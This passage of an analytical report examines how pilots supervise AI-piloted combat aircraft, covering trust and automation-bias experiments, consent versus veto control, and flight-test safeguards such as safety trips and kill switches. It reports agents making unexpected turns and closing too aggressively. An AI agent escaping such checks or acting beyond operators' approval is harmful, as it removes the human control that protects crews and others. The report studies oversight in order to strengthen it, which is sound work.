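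The formula also assumes that supervising is the operator's only job, but an F-22 pilot also has to fly, talk on the radio and avoid being shot down. If those tasks take half the pilot's time, each 30-second interaction takes a minute, and the estimate falls to three aircraft, before counting any time they spend waiting for the pilot. Fan-out is therefore more useful as an upper limit for quiet parts of a mission than for choosing how many aircraft a pilot should supervise in combat.

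One remedy is to give the aircraft broader orders. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes CCAs as responding to "intent-based commands", which specify the result the pilot wants. Such orders should shorten each interaction and let the aircraft work alone for longer, so the formula gives a higher number. But they give the agent more room to do something unexpected, and a pilot who rarely checks on it will need longer to work out why.

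Simulators can restore some of the missing demands. *Evaluating Pilots' Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory experiment in which pilots supervised four uncrewed aircraft during an attack on enemy air defences. The pilots had to destroy three ground vehicles and leave before enemy aircraft arrived, choosing which uncrewed aircraft to send against each missile site on the way. Each pilot flew two 45-minute missions. In one, the four aircraft started out identical. In the other, they started with different fuel and weapons, so the pilot had to keep track of what each could do.

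Myers gives the design but no results. In a very similar Air Force experiment, preliminary ratings from seven fighter pilots showed no clear difference in mental workload between matched and mixed teams. Seven pilots are too few to rule out a difference, and aircraft that start out identical differ once they have burned fuel and fired weapons. Both experiments also kept the number of aircraft at four, so neither can help the Air Force choose between three and eight aircraft.

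### Approval or veto

An air force can also reduce the pilot's workload by changing what happens when the pilot doesn't respond. Under management by consent, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it announces the action and carries it out unless the pilot vetoes it within a set time.

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 proposals during a busy mission, 95 right and five wrong. The pilot has time to examine 60 of them, including three of the wrong ones, and judges all 60 correctly. Under consent, where the agent acts only if the pilot approves, it carries out 57 right proposals and no wrong ones, but leaves out the other 38 right ones. Under exception, where it acts unless the pilot objects, it carries out all 95 right proposals and two wrong ones.

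The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. Two pointless changes of route would be acceptable in exchange for 38 useful ones, but two missiles fired at friendly jets would not. For weapons, the choice also affects which rules apply. A jet that fires unless the pilot objects is selecting its own targets, so under Directive 3000.09 it would be an autonomous weapon system, even with a pilot watching.

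In a 2002 experiment, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones that were searching for targets. The drones' decision aid was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others, and nobody told them which they had. Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative, although its effects on workload and trust varied with the other conditions. Twelve people and a fairly simple search task are weak evidence for a rule about air combat, but the result counts against the idea that more automation always helps a busy operator.

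Cummings and Mitchell's simulation helps explain why. Losing track of the situation cut the predicted number of drones an operator could control by 36%, even under management by exception, which should save the operator time. A pilot who doesn't know what the aircraft are doing can make little use of a veto.

Hobbs and Li suggest requiring human approval for separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a route, and letting the machine act under supervision when people cannot decide fast enough. Firing a missile fits neither case well, because it is a separate decision with grave consequences that the pilot may have only seconds to make.

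### Whether trust follows reliability

A pilot who trusts a poor agent will approve its mistakes, and one who distrusts a good agent will waste time checking it or stop using it. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the machine can do. According to Hobbs and Li, people generally begin by assuming that automation is perfect, and lose that trust quickly when it makes a mistake. People may also rely on automation more when they have too much to do, so pilots may be least inclined to check the agent when they are busiest.

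In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested this with 28 people in an F-16 simulator, half military pilots and half with almost no flying experience. Each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes while directing four CCAs from a tablet. In every mission they had to sort five radar sources into real targets and decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each source, and under the rules, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also check the score themselves by opening the readings from individual CCAs. After each decision, they saw a message showing whether they had been right.

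Participants' trust responded to the accuracy of the advice. On a scale from one to five, it averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in the two that began with bad advice. Trust responded less to changes in accuracy within a mission. When good advice turned bad partway through, trust was not significantly different from that in a mission with good advice throughout, and early bad advice had a similarly lasting effect. A pilot might therefore trust an agent for too long if it starts well and then meets an unfamiliar kind of jamming.

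The finding on first impressions is less secure than the overall link between trust and accuracy. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a real change in trust. The paper also describes its design inconsistently. In the text, the third mission begins with good advice, but in the table of conditions, the advice is bad throughout. CAE, the training company that employs both researchers, paid for the work.

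Scielzo and Lin had also hoped to detect trust from signals such as heart rate, but lost much of the data, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless sensors. Such signals are appealing because a pilot in a fight has no time to fill in a rating scale. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) worked on the same problem in Air Combat Evolution, the programme that later put AI agents into live dogfights.

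The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory collected some of the data in real aircraft, as it announced in *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting*. According to DARPA's 2021 account, the AI did not yet control the jet trainer. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands by hand, so the pilot in the back had the impression that the AI was flying. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*, the team modeled each pilot's trust from physiological data and from how the pilot used the system. Its next step was to compare that trust with what the autonomy could do.

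*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022) reports a related experiment with nine evaluation pilots. Each managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how their eyes moved between checking it and doing their own task, and how hard they were working. These measures agreed with ordinary trust questionnaires, but the researchers had not yet found a way to tell justified trust from too much or too little. A pilot who rarely checks the agent, for example, could have justified trust in it or too much.

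Later work, partly funded by the DARPA programme, tried to direct pilots' attention instead of only recording it. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, had participants do combat tasks during live manoeuvres while simulated agents appeared to fly the aircraft. Participants performed their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload when they used an aid that helped them divide their attention. The better performance is encouraging, but the rise in trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

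Trust also changes over weeks and months, which a simulator session cannot capture. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust forms, holds or declines during normal autonomous flights in a Canadian flight-test programme. It is a case study with no comparison group, so it can suggest causes but not separate them.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

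*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 9,000 adults from the general public, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

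People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could leave operators more likely to accept its mistakes than no introduction.

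However, changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, even with no time limit, when guessing would have given 50%, so they had good reason to listen to advice. The experiment measures how readily people defer to a machine, not how often a trained pilot would approve a bad target.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds and the survey group in 9.0%. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

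The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the AI or analyst as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction between the two. In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Cadets who believed an inaccurate description would have trusted the wrong adviser, so a squadron's briefing on a new agent needs to be accurate about its testing.

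Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% right during practice against the public's 52%, and more of them were men. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. A fairer test of training would compare cadets who had taken a course on AI with cadets who had not.

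Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is doubtful because it probably includes many cadets who were right from the start, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Each cadet saw five easy pictures, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, which is nearly all of them, yet the advice was right or wrong at random and should have contradicted the cadet in only about half. If the 45% figure were accurate, it would be a serious problem for an air force that wants its pilots to use good agents.

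A French experiment came closer to a CCA pilot's job. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) asked 40 military aircrew to fly low over terrain for 15 minutes in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a drone proposed a target by showing an image and a statement about where the target lay relative to a landmark. The crew member had up to ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were false.

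At first the aircrew did no better than chance. Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer, judging 160 proposals and learning after each one whether they had been right. A day later their error rate had fallen from 48% to 25%, and their average response time from 7.5 seconds to 6.0. The error rate of the 22 who did not get this training fell much less, from 51% to 43%.

This is the best evidence here that training can improve checking, and the training is inexpensive. Untrained participants were in effect guessing, but counting approvals would not have revealed this because a human was in the loop for every target. Even after training, the aircrew got one proposal in four wrong, on a geometry question much simpler than whether an attack is lawful. Perceived workload fell about equally in both groups, so Hurault and colleagues could not have identified the better checkers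 by asking participants how hard the task felt.

### How far simulators resemble combat

Nobody in these simulators could be killed or kill someone on their own side by mistake, so the experiments do not show how fear would affect checking. Fear might make pilots check more carefully, or it might make them approve any shot that could save them. The Iowa flights added the physical strain and some of the danger of real manoeuvres, but no enemy was trying to deceive the agent or the pilot.

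The sessions were also short. Participants who judge a target every 90 seconds for 15 minutes stay alert, but a pilot in the fifth hour of a quiet patrol may not. Few participants were the pilots who will do this job. The French aircrew had an average age of 24, half of Scielzo and Lin's participants could not fly, and the Air Force's preliminary results came from seven pilots. Experienced fighter pilots are scarce and busy, so researchers often have to choose between a realistic task with a few pilots and a simple task with many other people.

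Perhaps the most important difference is how often the machine was wrong. In the aircraft-identification and French experiments, half of the advice was false, which gave participants good reason to doubt it. The Air Force would not field an agent that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A pilot who has approved 200 good targets in a row may therefore be much worse at spotting a bad one than these experiments suggest.

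### Is the human check a formality?

Lauren Kahn, who also worked on both aircraft-identification experiments, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the load on people under stress. Kahn's example of a sensible alternative is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, for which the Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick because the computer flies that part better.

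*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, cites decades of research in which automation left people with a poor understanding of what the system was doing, a high workload and weaker manual skills. On this view, AI damages the abilities people need to check it. Critics often give the example of Patriot missile crews, who relied on automated settings before fatal accidents in 2003.

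Those who think checking can work point to measures an air force controls. Cropsey wants simpler displays and more simulator experiments before pilots take the risk in the air. Kahn argues that armed forces may be unusually well placed to manage the problem, because they can test their systems, train their users and write their procedures to an extent that few companies can. The French training and the Iowa attention aid are small examples of such measures working.

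The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even the HFES statement, which urges Congress to ban AI from defence and other critical uses, would exempt systems that show people what they are doing and will do next, provided testers have confirmed that people can detect and respond to the systems' errors. The two sides still disagree about whether an air force can meet these conditions when a pilot has ten seconds and is also flying a fighter.

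The French results suggest how a real check could become a formality even when pilots are well trained. Suppose an agent proposes 100 targets, five of them wrong, and a trained pilot misjudges a quarter of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones. The pilot would stop about four of the five bad attacks but also refuse about 24 good ones. Commanders would see many missed chances and few or no disasters, and might well tell pilots to trust the agent more. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures requiring operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even if the operators are unbiased.

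Better accuracy on both kinds of target would ease that pressure, which is a reason to spend money on displays and practice before adding to the things a pilot must approve. Squadrons could also measure directly how well pilots check an agent's proposals. Airport security agencies test screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and recording whether the screener reacts. Instructors could likewise insert false targets among an agent's proposals during exercises, count how many the pilots refuse, and repeat the test whenever the agent changes. The false targets would have to be rare, because pilots who expect a test on every second proposal will check far more carefully than they would in a war.

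## Flight tests with people ready to take over

Flight tests bring the agent, a real aircraft and its supervisors together in the air, where a mistake can kill someone. Test pilots and engineers therefore give an unproven agent more safeguards than it will have in a squadron. Air forces have used many of these safeguards on other new aircraft for decades, so they have more practice with them than with most of the controls planned for the CCA.

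### How testers contain an unproven agent

Testing begins on the ground. Shield AI, which supplies agents for both the X-62A and the CCA, describes three stages in *Autonomy for the World*. The agent flies in a simulator, then runs on real aircraft hardware, and only then flies under supervision. Before a live dogfight, the company expected its agents to shoot down the opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and to lose fewer than 10% of defensive ones. It also measured how smoothly they handled the controls.

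Engineers repeat the simulations many times because one good result is weak evidence that an agent will perform well again. Prince reports in *The AI Test Force* that Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said testers can ask a machine-learning agent to do the same thing twice and get completely different outcomes. On VENOM, an Air Force programme that fits six F-16s with agents, engineers can run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions vary. They then check that the agent's commands cannot break the aircraft or hurt the pilot, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*.

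The test plan that Hobbs and colleagues analysed for the hypothetical Have Leash test then limits what the agent can do in the air. A human pilot flies the aircraft into the test range before the agent takes over, and flies it out afterwards. Testers plan every scenario and try it in simulation beforehand. They also keep the aircraft within an altitude band high enough to rule out hitting the ground.

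Pilots end a practice fight with the call "knock it off". For the X-62A's dogfights, the criteria for stopping included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Because these limits were set beforehand, the crew did not have to decide during a hard turn whether the agent had gone too far.

If the agent goes too far, a safety pilot can switch it off. The X-62A's older protective system can also switch it off automatically, which testers call a "safety trip". Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that engineers did not change this system when they installed the agents, which was "hugely important". Testers could therefore rate every flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than flying an ordinary F-16. Gray added that after a trip, the situation seems to keep getting worse for a moment before it improves. A safety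 pilot who did not expect this might interfere with a recovery that was already working.

These protections also allow testers to approve new software quickly. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, in December 2022 engineers swapped one programme's agent for another's in minutes, and one team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. The unit that experiments with the CCA wants similarly quick updates. But a CCA has no safety pilot aboard and no protective system that has been in use for decades, so the X-62A's record only weakly supports approving CCA software as quickly.

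### The X-62A's dogfights, 2022 to 2023

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme started in simulation. In August 2020 an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe (The Washington Times, 2024), so it could make passes that no instructor would allow in real flight.

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. The team had no major problems but found differences from the simulations, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the team had completed 21 test flights in three periods, reprogramming the agents almost daily. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers updating the software overnight and flying it the next morning.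 Their changes came to more than 100,000 lines.

The agents then faced a real F-16 with a pilot in it. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to attacking ones, and finally had the two jets approach each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. A speaker in DARPA's video of the programme said that the agents broke none of the training rules, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

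This is good evidence that a test team can contain a machine-learning agent in a dangerous task, but weaker evidence about the safety pilot. If the jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft flying head-on would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Few people could notice a bad turn, decide to act and recover the aircraft in that time. In the closest passes, protection must have come mostly from the automatic trips and from how the team had set up the approach. The statement about the switch covers only the dogfights and excludes any times the automatic system may have taken control.

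The flights are even weaker evidence of the agent's skill, because neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said whether the agent or the human won.

Testers need pilots' judgment as well as measurements. Early in the flight tests, pilots noticed that Shield AI's agent closed too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the agent's training. According to the company, precision and safety improved in the next tests. Training an agent to win simulated fights encourages it to rush in, so a high score would not have revealed the problem. Leveson's theory calls for this kind of feedback from users to developers, though here it worked in a small team whose engineers and pilots met after each flight.

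### Real sensors and longer ranges

A test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft described the X-62A's limits in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The X-62A did not use real-world sensors, and its tests covered only air-to-air combat, without contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

In April 2026 testers addressed part of the first problem. An agent used live infrared sensor data to guide the X-62A towards a real T-38 jet, and made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Infrared data is harder to work with than a simulator's perfect record of where everything is. However, the T-38 was a friendly aircraft in a planned test, and the X-62A had not yet received its new radar.

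Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel test that put another company's agent on the jet and tried improved safety rules for keeping it within limits set by the users. The team finished ground testing for both programmes within three months. Lockheed Martin has also used the aircraft to test an agent that evades missiles, again with pilots aboard who could disengage it, according to The Aviationist (2026).

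VENOM extends this kind of testing to more aircraft. The modified F-16s first flew in June 2026 with pilots in control, so testers could check the new equipment before adding the agent. An agent took control in flight in July, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The pilot handled the take-off and was ready to step in at any time (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

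*AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that the pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control, and that engineers automated the jet's controls and sensors without altering its core software. The pilot can also stop one algorithm without stopping the rest, as an Air Force officer explains in The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). This is useful when an agent flies well but chooses poor tactics, though it also requires the pilot to keep track of which functions are running.

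DARPA plans to use these F-16s to test several agents at once. By September 2026, AI agents were routinely flying mock dogfights, and the next step was combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Agents had flown beyond-visual-range engagements in the X-62A as early as December 2022, but only against a simulated opponent.

In a dogfight, the safety pilot can see the other aircraft and recognise a dangerous approach. When the opponent is 40 miles away, the pilot cannot tell by looking outside whether an odd turn by the agent is a clever tactic or the result of a false radar track. The pilot can still prevent a collision, but is much less able to catch an agent that is pursuing the wrong target, which may be the more important mistake for the CCA.

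### What the CCA has done so far

The CCA has nobody aboard to take over, so its testers rely more on remote airspace, the link to the operator, and adding one risk at a time. Four tests in the second half of 2026 show how far the testing had progressed.

| Test | Who decided what | Target |
|---|---|---|
| YFQ-44A fires a missile, July | A human operator decided on the release, and the aircraft carried out the firing sequence | Digital |
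| F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A, October | The pilot gave broad orders, and the software chose how to carry them out | No shot reported |
| Several CCAs fly air combat tactics, November | An agent flew the tactics, and the division of work with people is unclear | Unclear |
| YFQ-42A fires a missile, November | Air Force policy reserves the release decision for a human operator | Digital |

Before the July shot, the YFQ-44A carried an inert missile so engineers could see how the weight and drag affected the aircraft's handling. They then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon before moving to a live missile, according to D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*. The AIM-120 is a radar-guided air-to-air missile, and the markings on this one suggested that it had a real warhead. It is unclear whether the operator who authorised the shot was on the ground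 or in another aircraft.

A digital target exists only in software, so the missile flew towards an empty point in the sky. This is a sensible choice for a first shot because it tests whether the order reaches the aircraft, whether the missile leaves cleanly, and whether it receives its guidance. But the operator already knew that the target was legitimate, because the test team had created it, so the shot barely tested the harder part of the operator's job, which is deciding whether a contact is an enemy.

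*F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in October an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time. Stassis compares the pilot to a quarterback, who directs an American football team's attack. Supervising the drone had previously been someone's only job, but in this test the supervisor also had to fly a fighter.

The following month, Shield AI's agent, Hivemind, flew CCAs in formation and through tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. According to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026), this was the first time CCAs had done so. Flying several aircraft adds the risk of collisions between them, and the operator has to keep track of more than one agent's planned actions.

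The YFQ-42A fired its first missile at the end of November, from an internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). During earlier flights with inert missiles, the Air Force had checked that the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). That check matters for human control because a pilot's decision protects nobody if the aircraft carries it out wrongly. Testers could also check that the missile stays in the bay when an operator withdraws approval at the last moment.

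Turkey has gone further in one respect, as its Kızılelma has shot down a real target drone with a radar-guided missile. But the person approving such a test shot has an easy decision, because testers clear the area and everyone knows what the target is.

None of the four American tests covered the whole combat task, in which a busy fighter pilot would have to approve a shot by one of several CCAs at a real aircraft that their sensors had found. Testing the parts separately makes it easier to trace a fault, but some of the accidents that STPA is meant to identify happen only when the parts work together.

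### The crash of 6 April 2026

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April, near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. Flights of the type stopped while ground testing continued. The Air Force and the company jointly reviewed the crash and traced it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change, and the type resumed flying on 21 May.

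An aircraft balances at its centre of gravity. The YFQ-42A's autopilot receives a desired movement, such as raising the nose at a certain rate, and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that would produce it. If the centre of gravity is further back than in the model, the same control movement may raise the nose much faster than intended. An autopilot can often correct for such an error while flying, but an aircraft that has just taken off has little height or speed to spare. The published explanation does not give the direction of the error or the source of the wrong figure. If someone entered the weight before the flight, a second person could check the entry in future, but a checklist would do little if the software calculated the weight alone.

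Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the cause lay in the autopilot, which is separate from the mission software that chooses tactics. The crash is therefore not an example of an AI agent choosing a dangerous manoeuvre, but it is relevant to controlling one because safeguards around an agent usually assume that the autopilot will fly the aircraft correctly. For example, a monitor might replace a reckless turn with a gentle one, but the aircraft could still crash if the autopilot flew the gentle turn incorrectly.

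Testers of the X-62A put a new agent on top of a protective system that dated from the 1990s, whereas the YFQ-42A relied on a new autopilot. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but the new one, designed for a fighter's harder manoeuvres, had flown only about 43. "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," Alexander told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

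The controls around the test were partly effective. The remote location protected people, the pause kept other aircraft of the type from repeating the accident, and the review found a cause that engineers could correct. The review's independence is harder to judge. General Atomics, which built the aircraft, conducted the review jointly with the Air Force, which wanted the aircraft quickly. The company does not identify the technical authorities who endorsed the fix. Less than four weeks after flights resumed, the Air Force ordered the design into production.

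Having two designs also allowed the programme to continue while one type stayed on the ground. Airmen of the Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A during the same week as the crash. A second design would not protect against a fault in software that both aircraft share. Once the Air Force has chosen one main supplier for the agent, a serious error in that software could ground both types or go unnoticed in both.

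### Test risk in place of operational risk

According to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Helfrich said the response to the crash validated the Air Force's approach of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", which would let it field the aircraft sooner. Acquisition and test risk is the chance of losing aircraft, money or time during development. Operational risk falls on the people who use the aircraft in service and anyone near them.

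There is a good argument for accepting some risk in flight tests. A crash in the desert with nobody aboard destroys an aircraft, while the same fault in a squadron might appear as an armed CCA took off from a crowded base. The risk is also easier to accept than it was with earlier fighters, whose test pilots could die. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, a test commander quoted by Prince, described the choice as a balance. Skipping tests would pass all the risk to fighting units, but an air force that tested forever would never deliver anything.

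But accepting more test risk reduces operational risk only if testing finds faults that would otherwise reach a squadron. Flying early can do this, because problems appear while engineers can still correct them. If the Air Force also fields the aircraft early, after fewer test flights, the squadron may get an aircraft with faults that those flights missed. The Air Force would then be accepting both kinds of risk. Helfrich's statement presents test risk both as a substitute for operational risk and as a way to go faster.

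One crash cannot validate the approach either. The review found a fault and the company fixed it, as any competent test programme would after losing an aircraft. Better evidence would be a count of the serious faults that squadrons discover after fielding but testers could have found. The Air Force could also state in advance what would make it slow down, such as a second crash from a related cause, so that it does not label every failure "failing forward", Helfrich's phrase for learning from the loss.

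### Rare events, enemies and tired people

A clean test record is weaker evidence about rare failures than it may seem. Suppose an agent completes 21 flights without a dangerous failure, and each flight has the same independent chance of one. If that chance were as high as 13%, the agent would still produce a clean record about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 clean flights. The X-62A's engineers changed its software almost daily, so each version probably flew only a few times.

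Software faults do not really occur at random. A fault that depends on an unusual load of fuel and weapons may appear every time the aircraft carries that load and never otherwise. Testers can therefore learn more from 40 different flights than from 40 similar ones, and they can use an STPA to help choose which conditions to vary. They can also try to provoke faults, as when a human pilot tried to break the limits that Singletary and colleagues had built into the X-62A's run-time assurance. These methods find more faults per flight, but testers cannot cover every condition that a war might produce.

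Jamming is difficult to test realistically. A jammer as strong as a major enemy's could disrupt airliners and other civilian users, so testers have to limit where and when they use one. They also may not want a rival to observe how their aircraft responds. They can simulate a lost link by switching it off, but a real enemy might block only some messages, leaving the operator with a display that is partly out of date.

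Deception is even harder to test, because it depends on an opponent who studies the agent and adapts. A test team can make a friendly jet imitate an enemy one, but the team will try only the tricks it has thought of, and the digital targets used so far involve no deception. The best available substitute for a real opponent is a separate team with time to study the agent and a reason to beat it.

Flight tests are also poor evidence of how tired people will perform at a wartime pace. A safety pilot has one main duty, knows the plan and is usually rested. A squadron at war may fly day and night for weeks, with maintainers loading new software between sorties and some pilots missing the briefing on what changed. The overnight software updates of 2023 worked with engineers close at hand, which a squadron at a remote airfield under attack can't count on.

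Exercises with ordinary units come closer to wartime conditions. In April, airmen who were not engineers or test pilots flew the YFQ-44A. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that CCAs would join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. A large exercise can produce crowded radios, late changes of plan and aircraft in unexpected places. If commanders ran one for several days at a wartime rate of flying, they could compare how often operators missed a CCA's errors on the first and last days.

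## What pilots and planners say about training and manuals

Major Greg Search flew test flights with a CCA in autumn 2025, and his job was to take over if the agent went wrong. The first time the autonomy software flew one of the aircraft, it had to hold a height and a speed inside an area marked on a map. Staying inside required it to work out which way to turn, which is easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot, but the aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn". Search commanded a heading that the team had planned before the flight, which reduced the risk that the jet would turn in another unexpected direction and hit another aircraft.

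Search does not explain what caused the turn, and a single flight cannot show how often agents make such mistakes. But the account shows that the rescue depended on preparation. The team had chosen a safe heading in advance and had an expert on the software on call throughout. As Search points out, a combat mission will have no such expert, and the Air Force cannot rely on the few people who now know these agents well.

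### Correct and unexpected

Search found changing roles harder than dealing with errors at high speed. With a single keystroke, a pilot became "something like a dog handler", who has to supervise an animal with ideas of its own.

When a machine behaves unexpectedly, crews traditionally assume a malfunction and fix it, or fall back on limits they have ranked in advance. This suits software that follows written rules, because it should do only what it was programmed to do. An AI agent is useful partly because it can find solutions its operator did not think of, so its behaviour can be unexpected and still correct. Stopping all unexpected behaviour would lose this benefit, but an operator who never intervenes will eventually allow a fault.

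According to Search, no existing guidance teaches operators to tell the two apart. Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter units for war, has drafted three volumes of flying manuals for the CCA, which Search has reviewed. For crewed aircraft, the usual three volumes cover training, evaluation and operating procedures, and the CCA drafts presumably do the same. The Air Force has not published the drafts, so outsiders cannot check what Search says they omit. Ordinary manuals describe the aircraft's systems and give checklists for normal flight and emergencies. They prepare an operator to approve or veto an action, but not to judge a turn that no checklist covers.

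Search rejects three easier remedies. Senior leaders could order units to use the aircraft in a certain way, but Search argues that the people who fight should decide what is valuable. A manual could tell operators to expect the unexpected, but that is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, but that policy covers every autonomous weapon and is the wrong place for details about one kind of turn.

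Search instead proposes a manual on how to supervise agents, whichever aircraft they fly. The Air Force already has manuals for flight test and for moving patients by air that apply to many types of aircraft. If an agent started cutting corners on patrol, headquarters could update one manual to cover every aircraft that uses the software. Under current arrangements, according to Search, the Air Force would probably change its service-wide rules, amend one aircraft's manual, or leave the problem unfixed.

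Air Combat Command has stressed that it wants CCAs to fit the command structures and legal frameworks that govern its other weapons, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*. Search's manual could fit within them because it would change how operators judge the aircraft but not who commands it.

### One patrol, graded for the agent

The manual would grade tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A pilot who has flown close air support in an F-16 for 20 years might struggle with a B-2's stealth missions, but an agent only turns inputs, such as a boundary, into outputs, whatever the mission. Research suggests that an agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape.

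Search also wants the manual to express the agent's reliability as probabilities, drawn partly from simulators. These could give operators a "heatmap" of how well the agent does each task. The manual would also account for the operator's spare attention, grading a task as harder when it needs commands more often than the operator can give them. Search says one person can fly one drone when landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds when the drones are patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one command every five minutes.

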